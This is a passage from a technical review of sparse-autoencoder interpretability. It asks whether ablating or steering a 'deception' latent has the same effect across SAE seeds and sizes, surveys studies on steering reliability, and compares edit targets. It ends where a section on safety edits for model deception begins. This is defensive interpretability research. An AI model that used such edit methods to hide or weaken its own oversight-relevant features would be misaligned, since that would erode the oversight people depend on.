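| 40 bluffs in games | "Falsehood" fires on 35 | "Deception" fires on 6, "poker" on 33 | "Deception" fires on 5, "poker" and "chess" on 34 |
| 20 concealed mistakes | No relevant latent fires | "Deception" fires on 14 | "Cover-up" fires on 17, "deception" on 2 |

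For white lies, the "deception" latent is about as good a target as the data allow, since a counterpart covers nearly the same inputs at all three sizes. For bluffs, the "poker" latent appears to have absorbed the concept. Ablating "deception" would leave 34 of the 40 bluffs untouched, and step 5 would show whether the model relies on "poker" for them. No latent covers concealed mistakes in the smallest dictionary, and a separate latent covers them in the largest, so an edit to "deception" covers them only at the middle size.

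The first step is the hardest because deception, unlike spelling, doesn't have a right answer for every token, and the table will omit any kind of lie that nobody thought to collect. There is no reliable automatic substitute either. *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes a search for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects when ablated. Some of the pairs it returned seemed unrelated, and others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt.

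## Comparing the effects of the same edit across dictionaries

Retraining the SAE and tracing the "deception" latent through several dictionary sizes shows whether the latent comes back and which inputs it covers, but not whether the edit has the same effect in each dictionary. Testing that requires making the edit with every dictionary and comparing the model's behavior. Few studies have done this, and the most complete one is about galaxies.

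### How to run the comparison

1. Train SAEs with several seeds at each of two or three sizes, and keep those that meet the same standard of reconstruction and sparsity.
2. Write down a rule that finds the latent in any of them, and decide what to do if it finds none. Apply the rule to data that the test won't use.
3. Fix the size of the edit.
4. Make the edit on the same prompts and at the same token positions each time, keep the reconstruction error, and measure the same outputs.
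5. Repeat the test with random directions of equal length, and with one direction that doesn't come from an SAE.
6. Report the result for every SAE, including the lowest and the highest.

Steering edits are easy to match in size, since one can scale every direction to the same length. The size of an ablation depends on the encoder, and rescaling it makes it a different edit. The engineer can run the ablation unscaled, then again with every nonzero change scaled to a common length. If the SAEs give different results the first time and the same results the second, their latents differ in how strongly they activate rather than in their decoder directions.

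The random directions show how much any edit of that size would change the output. The direction from outside the SAEs could be a difference in means, the average activation with the concept present minus the average without it. This direction is the same whichever SAE is being tested, so it provides a fixed baseline for judging how much the edit's effect varies across SAEs.

Both ablation and steering are worth testing. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had tied to it. They suggest that other latents carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from another token. Ablating a latent from each of ten SAEs could therefore have no effect, even though steering with those latents has ten different effects.

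Three seeds are very few for estimating the range of an edit's effects. If the effects in different runs are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next run's effect falls between the lowest and highest of n earlier ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That chance is 50% after three runs and 82% after ten, and it takes 39 runs to reach 95%.

### Fifteen dictionaries for one astronomical model

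AION-1 is a model trained on images, spectra and catalogue data from sky surveys. One of its inputs is a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Ihor Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image. The model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness in one colour band typically fell by 79%. The edit being tested is meant to undo this fall.

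Kendiukhov trained SAEs on activations from the sixth of the model's twelve encoder blocks, recorded with the map in place and with it displaced. For each SAE, Kendiukhov used the rule to pick the latents that fired much more when the map was in place and combine their directions into one vector. Kendiukhov then scaled this vector to the length of the difference in means and added it to the activations of 192 new objects with displaced maps. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that the edit restores, so 0% corresponds to the estimate with the displaced map and 100% to the estimate with the correct one.

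The comparison used fifteen dictionaries. Nine combined three sizes (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents) with three sparsity levels (k = 16, 32 and 64), and the other six repeated k = 32 with two further seeds at each size. Recovery ranged from 26.0% to 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. A random direction of the same length recovered 13.4%. The difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute, recovered 64.3%, and only two of the fifteen dictionaries did better.

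The runs with k = 32 separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings:

| Latents | Variance left unexplained | Recovery with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9%, 4.9%, 4.9% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 3.2%, 3.2%, 3.1% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 4.8%, 4.8%, 5.1% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% |

The three smallest SAEs reconstruct equally well with the same number of active latents, so the usual criteria don't favor any of them, but their recovery differs by 18.4 percentage points. On average they recover 44 points more than a random direction does, so the choice of seed changes the effect by about 40% of its average size.

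Dictionary size also matters, but the ranking of sizes changed with k. At k = 32, every SAE with 8,192 latents did worse than every SAE of the other two sizes. The largest dictionary did much better than the others at k = 16 but worst at k = 64. Kendiukhov ran only one seed at each setting with k = 16 or k = 64, so the change in ranking could be due to the seeds.

Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionary's edit would work best. The SAE that left the least variance unexplained (2.3%) recovered 53.5%. The SAE with the highest recovery left 6.7% unexplained, the most of all fifteen, and about 90% of its latents were dead.

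Whether this edit is well defined depends on the claim made about its effect. In all fifteen dictionaries, adding these latents restores more of the estimate than a random push does. Two other results depend on the seed, so a study with one seed could have reported either outcome for each. Adding the latents restores more than half of the loss in two of the three smallest SAEs at k = 32, and only one of the three largest SAEs at k = 32 beats the difference in means.

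The experiment is a limited test of single-latent edits because it combined several latents in each edit, and a single latent might vary more or less than a combination. It also tested steering at only one layer, did not test ablation, and compared averages over objects. The training software doesn't reproduce results exactly, so the 18.4 points include some variation that would occur even with the same seed. This matters little in practice, because anyone who retrains an SAE gets both kinds of variation. A larger limitation is that AION-1 is not a language model, and the spread may not be similar in one.

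### Stable effects in physics networks

One study seems to show the opposite, with effects that stay the same while the latents change. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) examined small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the one for heat spreading along a rod. For each of six equations, the researchers trained three networks with different seeds, then three SAEs on each network. The SAEs had little in common. Their matched latents had an average cosine of 0.35, compared with about 0.27 for the nearest of 512 random directions in this 128-dimensional space.

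For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, they ablated the latent whose activation followed it most closely. They then measured the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the resulting change in the output. For the heat equation, this share averaged 0.165, compared with 0.700 when they removed a principal component instead. They report that the share varied little between seeds for four of the six equations, and conclude that the localised effect is a property of the network and not of any one SAE.

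But the seeds in that comparison are the networks' seeds. The procedure trains three SAEs per network and ablates latents from only the first. The study therefore found that latents were unstable across SAE seeds and that localisation was stable across network seeds. It didn't measure whether the ablation has the same effect when the SAE changes.

The measure also makes stability easy to get. These networks compute their output as u = w·h + b, where h is the activation under study, so ablating latent k changes the output at each point by exactly

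zₖ(w·dₖ)

up to sign. The factor w·dₖ is the same everywhere, which means that the map of the effect is a scaled copy of the latent's own firing pattern. An L1 penalty encourages latents to fire in limited regions whatever the seed. Two latents could each affect a sixth of the grid and get the same score, even if they affect different sixths.

A comparison with randomly chosen latents of similar activity suggests the same conclusion. The average difference in localisation was only 0.03, and the paper's interpretation of the sign contradicts its definition of the difference. Under that definition, the random latents had more concentrated effects for four of the six equations.

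These networks would still be well suited to the missing test. Five of the six have a single output, so w is one direction out of 128, and two latents with a cosine of 0.35 could have the same effect. Patil and colleagues would only have to pick the best latent in each of a network's three SAEs and compare the maps point by point.

### Close matches that do nothing

Comparing an edit across SAEs requires a rule for finding the same latent in each one, and the usual rule picks the latent with the most similar direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests this rule on a small network whose true features are known. Mohamed Bal trained the network to represent 32 artificial features in eight dimensions, and it retained 22 of them. He then trained a good TopK SAE (k = 4) and a deliberately poor one (k = 13), each with 128 latents, and used the rule to match each feature to a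 latent in each SAE. To test a match, he presented the feature alone 500 times and ablated the matched latent.

In the good SAE, all 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. For two of them (9%), ablating the latent changed nothing because it never fired when the feature was present, even though both matches had cosines above 0.9999. In the poor SAE, ablating the matched latent had no effect for 17 of the 22 features (77%). The paper's abstract says all 17 matches passed the 0.90 threshold, but according to the main text only one did, so the 77% mostly reflects matches below the threshold.

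Bal later retrained both SAEs with the same settings on software that gives repeatable results. Two of 22 close matches (9%) in the good SAE again had no effect, as did three of 18 (17%) in the poor one. Retraining also raised the share of features with a close match in the poor SAE from about one in nine to 18 of 22.

The failures in the good SAE occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so this one fired for feature 1 but not for feature 8, even though its reversed direction matched feature 8 almost perfectly. Ablating the latent therefore could not remove feature 8. Steering could still produce feature 8, since a negative push along the latent's direction raised it about 310 times as much as it moved the other features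 on average.

This matters for comparisons between seeds, because another run could give the shared latent the opposite sign. A measure that ignores signs, such as PW-MCC, would then count the two latents as a perfect match, even though ablating one would remove feature 1 and ablating the other would remove feature 8. In Bal's data, cosine was also less closely related to the effect of ablation in the worse SAE. Among latents that fired, its correlation with how selectively ablation removed the feature (on a log scale) was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one.

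Bal repeated the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and estimating each concept's direction from eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. One failure in seven is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 58%. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the nearest latent can be a poor match. Before comparing effects, an engineer should check that the matched latent fires on the relevant inputs, which takes one pass through the encoder.

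### What exists for language models

No published study appears to take matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds on a language model, edit each one and compare the outputs. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable latents in groups for GPT-2, which measures how much each group contributes but not whether two matched latents have the same effect.

The closest work is *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026). In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ablated the same latents in six SAEs and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. All six started from the same seed so that latents with the same index could represent the same feature in each. Because a shared seed makes SAEs more alike, the paper treats their disagreement as a lower bound on the disagreement among SAEs with different seeds. This is plausible, but nobody has measured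 the latter.

The paper is mainly about how an ablation's measured effect depends on the positions at which it is measured. It also reports a coefficient for whether a ranking of latents by effect would stay stable under a change of dictionary. A stable ranking is a weaker requirement than a well-defined edit, because ablating a latent could change the probabilities by the same amount in two SAEs but favour different words in each.

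Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, didn't set out to test uniqueness, but one of their experiments applies a single editing rule to three dictionaries. They used public SAEs of three types, each with about 65,000 latents, for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, the rule selected the latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently so across versions of the prompt. They ablated all the selected latents at the last token of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error. The test used only questions that the model answered correctly without the edit, so accuracy started at 100%:

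| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a random sequence | 95.7% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Give the label for certain trigger words | 76.5% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Apply a rule about made-up categories | 71.3% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Translate a word | 89.9% | 72.9% | 66.0% |

Ablating equally large groups of other latents with similar activity left average accuracy between 92% and 99%, so the latents chosen by the selection rule do matter. But how much they matter depends heavily on the SAE. After the same instruction, the model still applied the made-up rule 71% of the time with one dictionary and 18% with another. Results for the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs differed by at most seven percentage points on three tasks and by 29 on the fourth.

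This is evidence that the effect of such an edit depends on the type of SAE. It doesn't show whether the effect varies across seeds, because there was only one SAE of each type. The rule selected between 4 and 78 latents, but the larger groups didn't have the larger effects. The ReLU SAE had the most latents selected for three of the four tasks and the weakest effect on all four.

The missing experiment could be run with existing methods. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. A latent that appears in most of these SAEs could be ablated and steered in each one that contains it.

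### How much one latent's effect varies

Even with a fixed dictionary, the effect of an edit depends on its strength and on the prompt. Studies of this variation mostly provide evidence about how well steering works, because they don't compare the same latent across dictionaries. They are still relevant here because the variation can be mistaken for disagreement between dictionaries or hide it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength of steering and whether they steered with one latent, several latents or a random direction. One latent for Gemma-2-2B had a label about the model disclaiming feelings because it is an AI. Without steering, 97% of replies to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. With moderate negative steering, 61% did, and the share of replies using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, though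 the replies stayed fluent. The effects of steering with a similarly labelled latent for Qwen3-1.7B matched the label even less. Disclaimers were most common without steering, at 87.5%, and almost disappeared with strong steering in either direction.

Comparing two SAEs at a single strength can therefore mislead. Their latents might produce the same sequence of changes but at different strengths, so they would seem to disagree unless the full curves were compared. Two edits can also seem to agree because both have broken the model. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the Qwen latent upwards by a moderate amount, vocabulary variety fell to 46% of normal and only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, but the standard check for repetitive text flagged none of the 96.

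Their results also show why edits must be compared at equal size. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing three latents down together by 10 units each ruined 21% of replies to unrelated tasks, while pushing one of them down by 10 ruined none. The three directions added together are 1.79 times as long as one, and pushing the single latent down by a matching 17.9 units ruined 12.5% of replies, which is not clearly different from 21% in samples of 24. Random directions of that length ruined none, so the direction matters, but three latents may have ruined more replies than one only because the edit was larger.

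Effects also vary between prompts. Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They had enough data for 10,632 latents related to which country a city is in. Only 25 of these, about 0.2%, changed the scores in nearly the same direction every time. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that mostly stayed within a few directions. Many of the others fitted none of the patterns they tested for, though how many depends partly on where they set their thresholds.

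Among 239 latents selected for copying, labelling, rule-following and translation, three affected the output in a consistent direction. We would expect this of a latent that helps with copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" should make different words more likely. Such a latent can be essential to a task without having a fixed effect on the output. Testing one SAE on prompts about apples and another on prompts about cars would make identical latents look different, so the effects have to be compared on the same prompts, one prompt at a time.

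An engineer might hope to choose latents whose effects are consistent and narrow before steering with any of them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried this with 300 latents in each of four models. Consistency is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between the change in output scores on one text and the mean change over all texts. Side effects are the number of latents in a later layer that move noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan predicted both from properties that one can compute without steering, such as how close the latent's direction is to its neighbours and which other latents fire with it. The table compares latents predicted to be clean with latents predicted to be messy, on new text:

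| Model | Consistency, clean and messy | Side effects, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (could be chance) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Prediction works to some extent, but it improved both measures only in GPT-2. The most useful property in GPT-2 was the crowding of directions around the latent, while in Gemma it was the length of the encoder vector.

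In one check, Duan replaced Llama SAEs that had about 32,000 latents with SAEs that had about 128,000, and kept everything else the same. The properties still predicted how latents would behave, though somewhat less well. But choosing latents by these predictions no longer reduced side effects. It improved only consistency, and only when the predictions relied on how strongly each latent writes directly to the output words. A screening rule that works for one dictionary therefore needs to be tested again on another. Duan didn't match latents between the two sizes, so the check can't show whether a latent that steers cleanly in the smaller dictionary has a counterpart that does so in the larger one.

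## Choosing between one latent, a group, a subspace and a supervised direction

After testing the "deception" latent, an engineer can keep editing it, edit it together with similar latents, remove the subspace that a group of latents spans, retrain the SAE to make its latents more stable, or learn a direction from labelled examples. Edits to groups and subspaces tend to vary less between dictionaries because they depend less on the exact direction that training gave each latent, but they also change more of what the engineer wanted to leave alone.

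### One latent

A single latent is the narrowest target. Ablating it changes activations only on the tokens where it fires, and only along one direction. If the latent appears in nearly every training rerun, fires on the same tokens and has the same effect each time, there is no reason to edit anything broader.

Such a latent can still steer poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives latents in Gemma 2 SAEs two scores, both based on the vocabulary words that a latent's direction favours most. The input score measures how well those words fit the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they fit what the model writes when steered. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The study steered with one latent at a time and did not test how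 several combine.

### A group of latents

One kind of group consists of a latent's counterparts from several training runs. Suppose their directions all have the same cosine c with one another, and the engineer steers with the average of N of them. Another engineer does the same with N other runs. The cosine between the two averages is

Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c)

If c is 0.5, this is 0.5 for one run each, 0.89 for eight and 0.98 for forty. The formula is the same as the earlier one for ρ² when p tests measure a factor, with runs in place of tests and c in place of λ². Averaging over more runs makes a direction more reproducible for the same reason that adding tests makes a factor more determinate.

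The average converges on what the counterparts share, which may not be what the engineer wanted. Its cosine with any one counterpart approaches √c, or 0.71 in this example. This reproducible direction is therefore about 45 degrees from the latent the engineer labelled and tested, so it needs its own label and tests.

Ablating a feature as a group of latents requires finding every copy of it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines eight SAEs in two ways. Bagging averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds, so each latent contributes only zⱼdⱼ/8. If all eight SAEs have found a feature, ablating one copy removes about an eighth of it. Boosting trains each SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which leaves fewer duplicates.

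The difference showed up when Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender from a classifier of professions, trained on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ablated the 20 latents most associated with gender. On a scale where 1 matches a classifier trained on balanced data, bagging scored 0.021, boosting 0.066, and a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble 0.047. Bagging also scored lowest for the other three pairs of professions. If each feature has eight copies, 20 latents cover only two or three features.

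The ensembles' higher stability scores are weak evidence that ensembling makes individual latents more reproducible. On Gemma-2-2B, bagging scored 0.63, boosting 0.58 and the single large SAE 0.27. The score is each latent's highest cosine with any latent in four other runs, and four bagged ensembles contain 32 SAEs. If a latent appears in only one in ten SAEs, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one of the 32 contains a match.

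The other kind of group comes from a single dictionary. In the earlier coverage table, the "poker" latent fired on most bluffs in place of the "deception" latent, so ablating both would cover nearly all the bluffs. But the "poker" latent presumably also fires on many poker texts without bluffing, and ablating both would change those too.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested a rule for building such groups. Existing methods rank latents by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation between wanted and unwanted outputs, and steer with the top 100 or more. The new rule keeps only some of the top latents and replaces the rest with latents whose directions are similar to those of the latents it kept, giving less weight to less similar ones. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three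 tasks and four ranking statistics, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most.

Adding similar latents helped more than adding random ones. When Liu and colleagues used one of the statistics to steer Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text, the top latents alone succeeded 65.6% of the time. Adding random latents from the ranking raised this to 67.0%, and adding the top latents' neighbours instead raised it to 70.2%. Selecting ten times as many latents gave only 66.2%.

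The study's examples also show how a group loses selectivity. A latent for strong frustration or anger had profanity as a neighbour, at a cosine of 0.20. A latent for differing perspectives in relationships had much closer neighbours, at 0.54 and 0.44, but their labels were about women's health in the workplace and programming errors. Fluency hardly changed, but a fluency score doesn't show whether the model now writes differently about women's health. The study used one dictionary per model, so it doesn't show whether the rule would build an equivalent group in another dictionary.

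### A subspace

Removing a subspace goes further, because the result no longer depends on how the dictionary divides the subspace into directions. Let the columns of U be directions of length one, at right angles to one another, that span the same subspace as the chosen latents. The edit is

x → x − UUᵀ(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean activation. This sets the part of x that lies in the subspace to its average value. Every dictionary whose chosen latents span that subspace gives the same edit, as dictionaries A, B and C did for the plane.

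Setting the part of an activation that lies in the subspace to its average is usually safer than setting it to zero, because activations are not centred on zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found that the cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine of 0.36, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean. Zeroing a subspace can therefore also remove part of a component that nearly all activations share.

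In practice, two runs give slightly different subspaces. If both have the same number of dimensions and the largest angle between them is θ, the two edits to an activation x differ by at most sin θ times the length of x − x̄. At 10 degrees, this is 17% of that length. An engineer can calculate this bound before any intervention, but still has to measure the effect on the output.

Removing a subspace also removes a share ‖Uᵀq‖² of the squared length of any other concept's unit direction q. This share averages 0.2% for a random q and ten dimensions out of 4,096, but it can be much larger for related concepts. If the subspace contains the directions for deception, fiction and surprise, the edit removes all three. The edit also acts on every token, whereas ablating latents changes only the tokens on which they fire.

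A subspace edit therefore makes sense only when the subspace is small, like the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. GPT-2's unstable latents occupied a region of some 450 dimensions, which would be too large.

### A steadier dictionary

An engineer who can train the SAE may be able to make its latents more reproducible instead of widening the edit to a group or subspace. The iSAE and the dictionary initialised from pooled stable latents were two attempts to do this. Any new dictionary may lack the latent the engineer tested in the old one, so the engineer has to repeat the tests.

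Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the sum of the SAE's squared weights. They fixed the length of every decoder direction at one, so the decoder's share of the penalty was constant and the penalty could shrink only the encoder weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the third layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and counted shared latents as Paulo and Belrose did. The penalty raised the fraction of live latents that were shared from under 2% to about 35%.

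However, most latents died. At k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 remained alive in the SAE used for steering. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The initial 2% was also very low. Paulo and Belrose found 42% of latents shared on the larger Pythia-160M, so the penalty may partly make up for some other problem in this training setup.

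Jedryszek and Crook tested steering by sampling 300 live latents from each SAE, steering with each latent on three prompts, and having GPT-5.1 judge whether the output had moved towards the latent's label. Success rose from 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) to 72 of 555 (13.0%) with the penalty. The second total is smaller because they left out 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 latents, which had no valid explanation. If attempts with those latents counted as failures, the rate would be 72 of 900 (8.0%), and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance. An engineer can reasonably ignore latents without a label, but the 13.0% rate applies only to labelled ones.

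The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents might have learned similar ones, but they did not train one. Their overlap measurements support this suspicion. At k = 40, the average absolute cosine between live latents was 0.042 with the penalty and 0.043 without it, so the penalty didn't improve steering by spreading the directions apart. The researchers attribute the gain to the removal of weak or redundant latents. Even if the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, it could be a convenient way to find a suitable size. But steering success in one SAE doesn't show that the same edit would have the same effect after retraining, which nobody has tested for this method.

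*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a different remedy for vision models. Each direction must stay close to a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are cluster centres of the activations. The resulting dictionaries agreed well between runs, but Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every run had started from the same dictionary. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start:

| SAE for Pythia-160M | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
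|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The distance is one minus the average cosine of matched latents. The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed more between runs and reconstructed better than the archetypal one. When both kinds started from random dictionaries, the distance to the nearest latent in the other run fell to about 0.17 for TopK SAEs but only to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs after 50 million tokens. These results cover one layer of one language model and a small set of images, with no search over settings, but they are strong evidence that the shared start caused most of the reported stability.

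Starting from the same reference points every time can still be useful, because a laboratory's edits will then change less when it retrains. But this agreement comes from a convention, as it would if everyone used the same published SAE, so it isn't evidence that the data determine the latents.

Ordered SAEs are designed to reduce the ambiguity during training. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct the input as well as possible. They prove that this fixes the order of the latents if the dictionary is already unique in every other respect. This helps little with editing, because reordering changes a latent's number but not its effect.

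On artificial data with 100 features, ordered SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs. In ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents for Gemma-2-2B, roughly the first thousand latents were more stable than in a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes. Later latents were less stable, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than for either Matryoshka design that Wang and colleagues tried. An engineer could therefore prefer latents near the front, but a rare concept such as deception may well come late in the order.

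### Directions that overlap less

Miller and colleagues' overlap penalty, which they combine with changes to the model itself, is meant to improve selectivity, not stability. They tested it using 12 latents for men's first names and 30 arithmetic word problems about men. In each of 3,960 cases, whenever one name's latent fired, they switched it off and added another name's direction. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, while arithmetic accuracy was about the same.

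There is weaker evidence that the penalty better preserved the rest of the answer. The wording overlap before and after the swap was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but two milder penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. Changing a name also shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that the model's reasoning depends on.

### Whether SAE steering beats simple baselines

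All these remedies assume that a dictionary is worth using. *AxBench* tested this on 500 concepts taken from the labels of public Gemma 2 SAEs. For each concept, supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples. A language model then graded steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the harmonic mean of the grades gave the score. These are averages over two layers in each of two models:

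| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

In *AxBench*, single latents did worse than the difference in means. Using labelled examples to choose the latent greatly improved detection but not steering. *AxBench* attributes part of the poor result to the latents' automatic labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

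Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that better-chosen latents steer much better. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. For each latent, they looked for a tag that predicted where it fired. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several sites steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in *AxBench*, but prompting still worked better.

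Part of this gain comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new tags. But selection also helped by itself, since the latents that the procedure picked steered better than random ones even under their original automatic labels. Leaving out the output score made little difference. The choice of steering strength probably doesn't explain the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen write that they chose it for each latent while *AxBench* used one strength for all, but *AxBench* describes choosing it for each concept.

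The two studies address different questions. The reply shows that some latents steer well towards some tag, but an engineer usually starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. If "deception" isn't one of the tags in the 50 best pairs, the result doesn't help. The reply also took the scores for most of the simple methods from *AxBench* instead of rerunning those methods on the new tags, so it can't show that latents beat a difference in means for the same concept. The procedure also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

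The evidence for steering with groups of latents is stronger. In Liu and colleagues' tests, steering Llama-2-7B away from toxic text succeeded 67.9% of the time with the difference in means and 74.5% to 85.3% of the time with groups chosen by the new rule. But on Gemma-2-2B, all four groups were slightly worse than the difference in means at resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory.

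### A supervised direction is not unique either

A difference in means doesn't depend on an SAE's seed or size, and for AION-1 it did better than all but two of fifteen dictionaries. But a supervised direction does depend on the method used to compute it. The difference in means and the linear classifier detect concepts almost equally well from the same examples, yet the difference in means has a steering score of 0.239 and the classifier has 0.098.

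A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose lying raises two coordinates of the activation by 1 each, but for unrelated reasons the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The difference in means is (1, 1). If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without lying, and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group, the best linear classifier has the direction

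Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1/9, 1)

because the second coordinate is more reliable evidence. The two directions are 39 degrees apart. Steering with the classifier's direction changes the second coordinate nine times as much as the first, although lying changes both equally.

Whether the difference in means or a classifier's direction works better can depend on the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference in means resolved knowledge conflicts 60.3% of the time. The classifier's direction resolved them 42.4% of the time, barely above the 41.1% without steering. On Llama-2-7B, the classifier's direction did slightly better on all three tasks.

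The direction also depends on the examples. Suppose two engineers each collect n independent examples with the concept and n without it. Let Δ be the true difference in means and T the total variance within each group. The expected cosine between their two estimates is roughly

‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2T/n)

If T is ten times ‖Δ‖², this is 0.78 with 72 examples of each kind and 0.98 with 1,000. More data can remove this disagreement, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that some SAE latents stay unstable even after very long training.

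Collecting more data of the same kind won't remove a bias in the examples used to estimate a supervised direction. If most of the examples of lying are bluffs in card games, the direction will also encode poker. But engineers can publish the examples and the estimator, and critics can replace either one and repeat the edit. With an SAE latent, the corresponding choices are harder to inspect because they depend partly on the random seed.

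### Choosing by test outcome

The table is for an engineer who has already retrained the SAE, traced the latent through SAEs of other sizes and compared effects. If the aim is only to change the model's behaviour, it is usually better to try a prompt or fine-tuning first.

| Test outcome | What to edit | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The latent returns almost always, fires on the same tokens and has the same effect | The single latent | Whether its output score is high enough for steering |
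| The direction returns, but the latent fires on different tokens | Steer with the latent, but don't ablate it | Whether the sign and the effect agree between runs |
| Other latents cover some of the concept's inputs | A group that includes them | Effects on inputs where those latents fire without the concept |
| Single latents change, but they span the same small subspace | The subspace, set to its mean | How much of related concepts the edit removes |
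| Neither the latent nor a small subspace returns, but people can label the concept | A supervised direction | Other estimators and separately collected examples |
| Nothing returns, and nobody can label the concept | Nothing, or one latent with a claim limited to that SAE | Whether a steadier dictionary has a suitable latent |
| Latents match, but their effects differ | A supervised direction, or the latent with its full range of effects reported | Whether the disagreement remains at equal edit size |

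The "deception" latent fits more than one row of the table. It reappeared in 70 of 95 reruns, but a separate "poker" latent covers most bluffs. Adding "poker" to the edit would help in this dictionary, but another run might divide the bluffs differently. A direction learned from examples of white lies, bluffs and concealed mistakes is probably a better target. The engineer should compute it with at least two estimators and from two separate sets of examples, then compare the effects of the resulting edits, as with SAEs trained from different seeds.

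## Judging safety edits made through latents

People rely on safety edits in situations that nobody has tested. If an engineer ablates a "deception" latent to stop a model from lying, the model also has to stop lying in conversations unlike the test prompts. Researchers have published results for four such uses of latents, and the evidence covers a wider range of situations for some than for others.

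### Removing hazardous knowledge

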